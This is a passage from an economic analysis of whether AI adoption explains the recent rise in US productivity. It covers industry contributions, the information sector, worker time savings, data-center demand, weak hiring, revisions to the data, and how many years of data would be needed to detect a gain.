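Its economists calculated how much each industry contributed, which depends on the industry's productivity growth and its size. Retail trade, information, professional and technical services, and real estate and rental contributed most in both periods, and their contributions nearly doubled on average. Mining and the manufacture of nondurable goods went from small or negative contributions to meaningful positive ones. The growth was narrower than in the 2010s. When the economists added up the contributions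 from lowest to highest, the total stayed below zero until it covered about 64 percent of the economy's value added.

Productivity grew faster in industries where more firms used AI, by about 0.2 percentage points a year for each additional percentage point of firms using it. Differences in AI use accounted for 19 percent of the variation in growth between industries, but for less than 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to productivity growth had risen since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although a smaller share of manufacturers reported using AI.

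The 0.2 points are also too large to be the effect of AI alone. If they were, AI use by 10 percent of firms would add 2 points a year to national growth, more than the entire pickup of 1.3 points. That is implausible when the median large firm planned to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026. Industries that were already growing fast, such as software, probably adopted AI earlier. The Kansas City Fed also cautions that cause and effect may run in both directions.

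Output per worker in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers, rose 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.17 percent for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). Since 2010, growth has averaged 7.68 percent in the sector and 1.22 percent in the whole economy.

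The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7 percent of output. Its growth was 6 percentage points faster than usual, which would add about 0.4 points to growth in the whole economy, nearly half of the amount by which national growth exceeded its average since 2010.

Some of this may come from programmers working faster with AI, but new data centers would produce the same result. Suppose 1,000 information workers produce $585 million a year, the sector's average at the start of 2024. A data center then opens with 10 employees and adds $75 million. Output per worker rises by nearly 12 percent, although the original 1,000 workers work just as before. Much of the $75 million pays for chips, so TFP may hardly change. If the customers are other businesses, their payments to the data center reduce their own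 value added.

### The case that AI already raises growth

Better evidence for an AI effect comes from a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming that asked workers how much time generative AI had saved them. The savings were close to zero before ChatGPT, 1.41 percent of all work hours at the end of 2024 and 2.17 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If all that time had become output, AI would have added about 0.7 points a year to productivity growth in the first two years and about 0.5 points a year since. This would account for more than half of the amount by which recent productivity growth exceeds the 2007 to 2019 rate of 1.5 percent a year.

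On this view, AI could have contributed to the pickup before many firms had officially adopted it, since employees often use chatbots on their own. Steady productivity growth also doesn't rule out a growing AI effect on output, because AI's contribution to growth depends on how much the time savings increase each year, not on how large they already are. If AI saved 2 percent of hours both this year and next, it would add nothing to next year's growth.

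But people probably haven't turned all of the time saved into output, since they also spend it on breaks or on work their customers don't pay for. Business executives estimate that sales per employee rose by an average of 0.29 percent over three years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. That is a fifth of what the recent time savings imply, though executives may not notice small gains.

Technology executives are more confident. Brown (2026) reports in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* that they described major productivity gains at a Federal Reserve conference in November. Technology companies may well benefit first, because coding is one of the tasks AI does best. But they also sell AI, and their experience is weak evidence about hospitals or shops.

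The official figures may also be too low because of the productivity J-curve, if firms are putting a lot of unrecorded work into reorganizing around AI. Nobody yet knows how much of this work they are doing. If most have only bought chatbot subscriptions, the error may be small.

Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, opened the same conference by saying that AI could speed up innovation and keep growth well above its long-run average (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). He also warned that investors might not get the returns they expect, which could lower share prices and raise unemployment.

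### Building data centers versus using them

Building data centers raises demand as soon as companies begin to spend. Using the finished data centers may raise supply, because people can produce more in the same hours. Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson made this distinction in November, saying that the buildout was pushing up demand and inflation now and that productivity gains might lower prices only in the future (Schneider 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

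Extra demand can also raise measured productivity for a while. Suppose an electrical contractor's staff are idle for a tenth of their paid hours. If a data center order fills that time, output per hour rises by 11 percent, though nobody has become better at the job. If the contractor hires more electricians to meet the order, hours rise along with output and productivity stays about the same. This is why the San Francisco economists corrected TFP for how intensively firms use their resources.

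The demand effect can explain only a limited part of the pickup. Furman estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of higher share prices. If that gain had come over two years with no extra hours worked, output per hour would have grown 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points a year faster. The effect would also fade when construction stopped expanding, whereas time saved by using AI would keep output per hour at a higher level.

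Recent price data are a hint about which effect is currently larger, because a productivity gain lowers costs while extra demand tends to raise prices. Bureau of Labor Statistics data show that the price of what American businesses produce rose 4.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but labor costs per unit of output rose only 1.4 percent. This fits Jefferson's account, and Carollo and colleagues found that the buildout had raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to affect headline inflation. However, many other things influence prices, so this doesn't rule out a productivity gain from AI.

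### Weak hiring

Productivity also rises if output keeps growing while firms stop hiring. American employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026, and the economy lost jobs in November. Reuters noted that the productivity surge could explain why hiring was weak despite rapid GDP growth. Weak hiring could also have caused the surge.

New employees usually produce less while they learn. Suppose a firm has 100 experienced workers and decides not to hire a trainee who would have produced half as much as each of them. Its output per hour is then 0.5 percent higher than it would have been with the trainee, although nobody works faster. If firms across the country each hired one fewer trainee for every 100 experienced workers, national productivity would rise by about the same amount, but only once.

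Weak hiring could be an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a relative decline in employment among young US workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. But firms may also hire less because borrowing is expensive or demand is uncertain, and national figures on output and hours look the same in each case.

Output per worker across the economy can also rise when workers move to industries with higher output per worker, even if no industry becomes more productive. If one worker in every 1,000 moved from an average job to one in the information sector and produced as much as the people already there, the increase would be about 0.3 percent.

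### How large a gain would have to be to show

If AI saved a net 1 percent of all working hours over two years and all of that time became output, productivity growth would be half a percentage point a year higher. That is about what the worker survey implies for the period since the end of 2024.

A half-point gain from AI would be small compared with the usual variation in productivity growth. Between the start of 2024 and mid-2026, quarterly growth in output per hour ranged from −1.0 to 5.2 percent at an annual rate, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, roughly four times the gain. The gain would also be smaller than the typical revision to a quarterly figure.

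| Quarter | Earlier estimate, annual rate | Later estimate, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 comes from the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), and the other estimates come from Reuters and Bureau of Labor Statistics releases. The revisions average 0.8 percentage points, and they affect annual growth as well. In January 2026, the Bureau reported that productivity had risen 1.9 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025. By August, the figure was 2.6 percent, though for a slightly broader group that includes farms.

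Averaging over several years reduces the noise, but how fast depends on its source. If each quarter's variation is independent, the two-year average still has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points a year, more than the gain. If the variation comes from errors that reverse, such as output recorded a quarter too early, only errors at the start and end of the period matter, and the standard error is about 0.25 points a year.

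The quarterly swings in productivity growth since 2024 look more like errors that later reverse than independent changes. If quarters were independent, full-year growth should have a standard deviation of about 1 point. The actual figure is about 0.5, as reversing errors would produce, but ten overlapping observations are weak evidence.

The table shows how long economists would need to wait for an 80 percent chance of detecting a productivity gain from AI, if they already knew how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

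| Extra growth from AI, points a year | Years of data if errors reverse | Years of data if quarters are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | nearly 800 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 31 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 |

A gain as small as the one executives reported would be almost impossible to detect in national data, but a gain of 2 percentage points a year would be obvious fairly soon. Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, in which GDP grows 5.4 percent in 2030 instead of 2 percent, would stand out within a year.

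Nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI. If the baseline is 1.5 percent a year, the growth rate from 2007 to 2019, then AI and all other factors account for 0.9 points of the latest annual figure. If the baseline is the average rate since 1947, they account for only 0.3 points. The difference between the two baselines is larger than the half-point gain, and more years of national data would not show which one is right.
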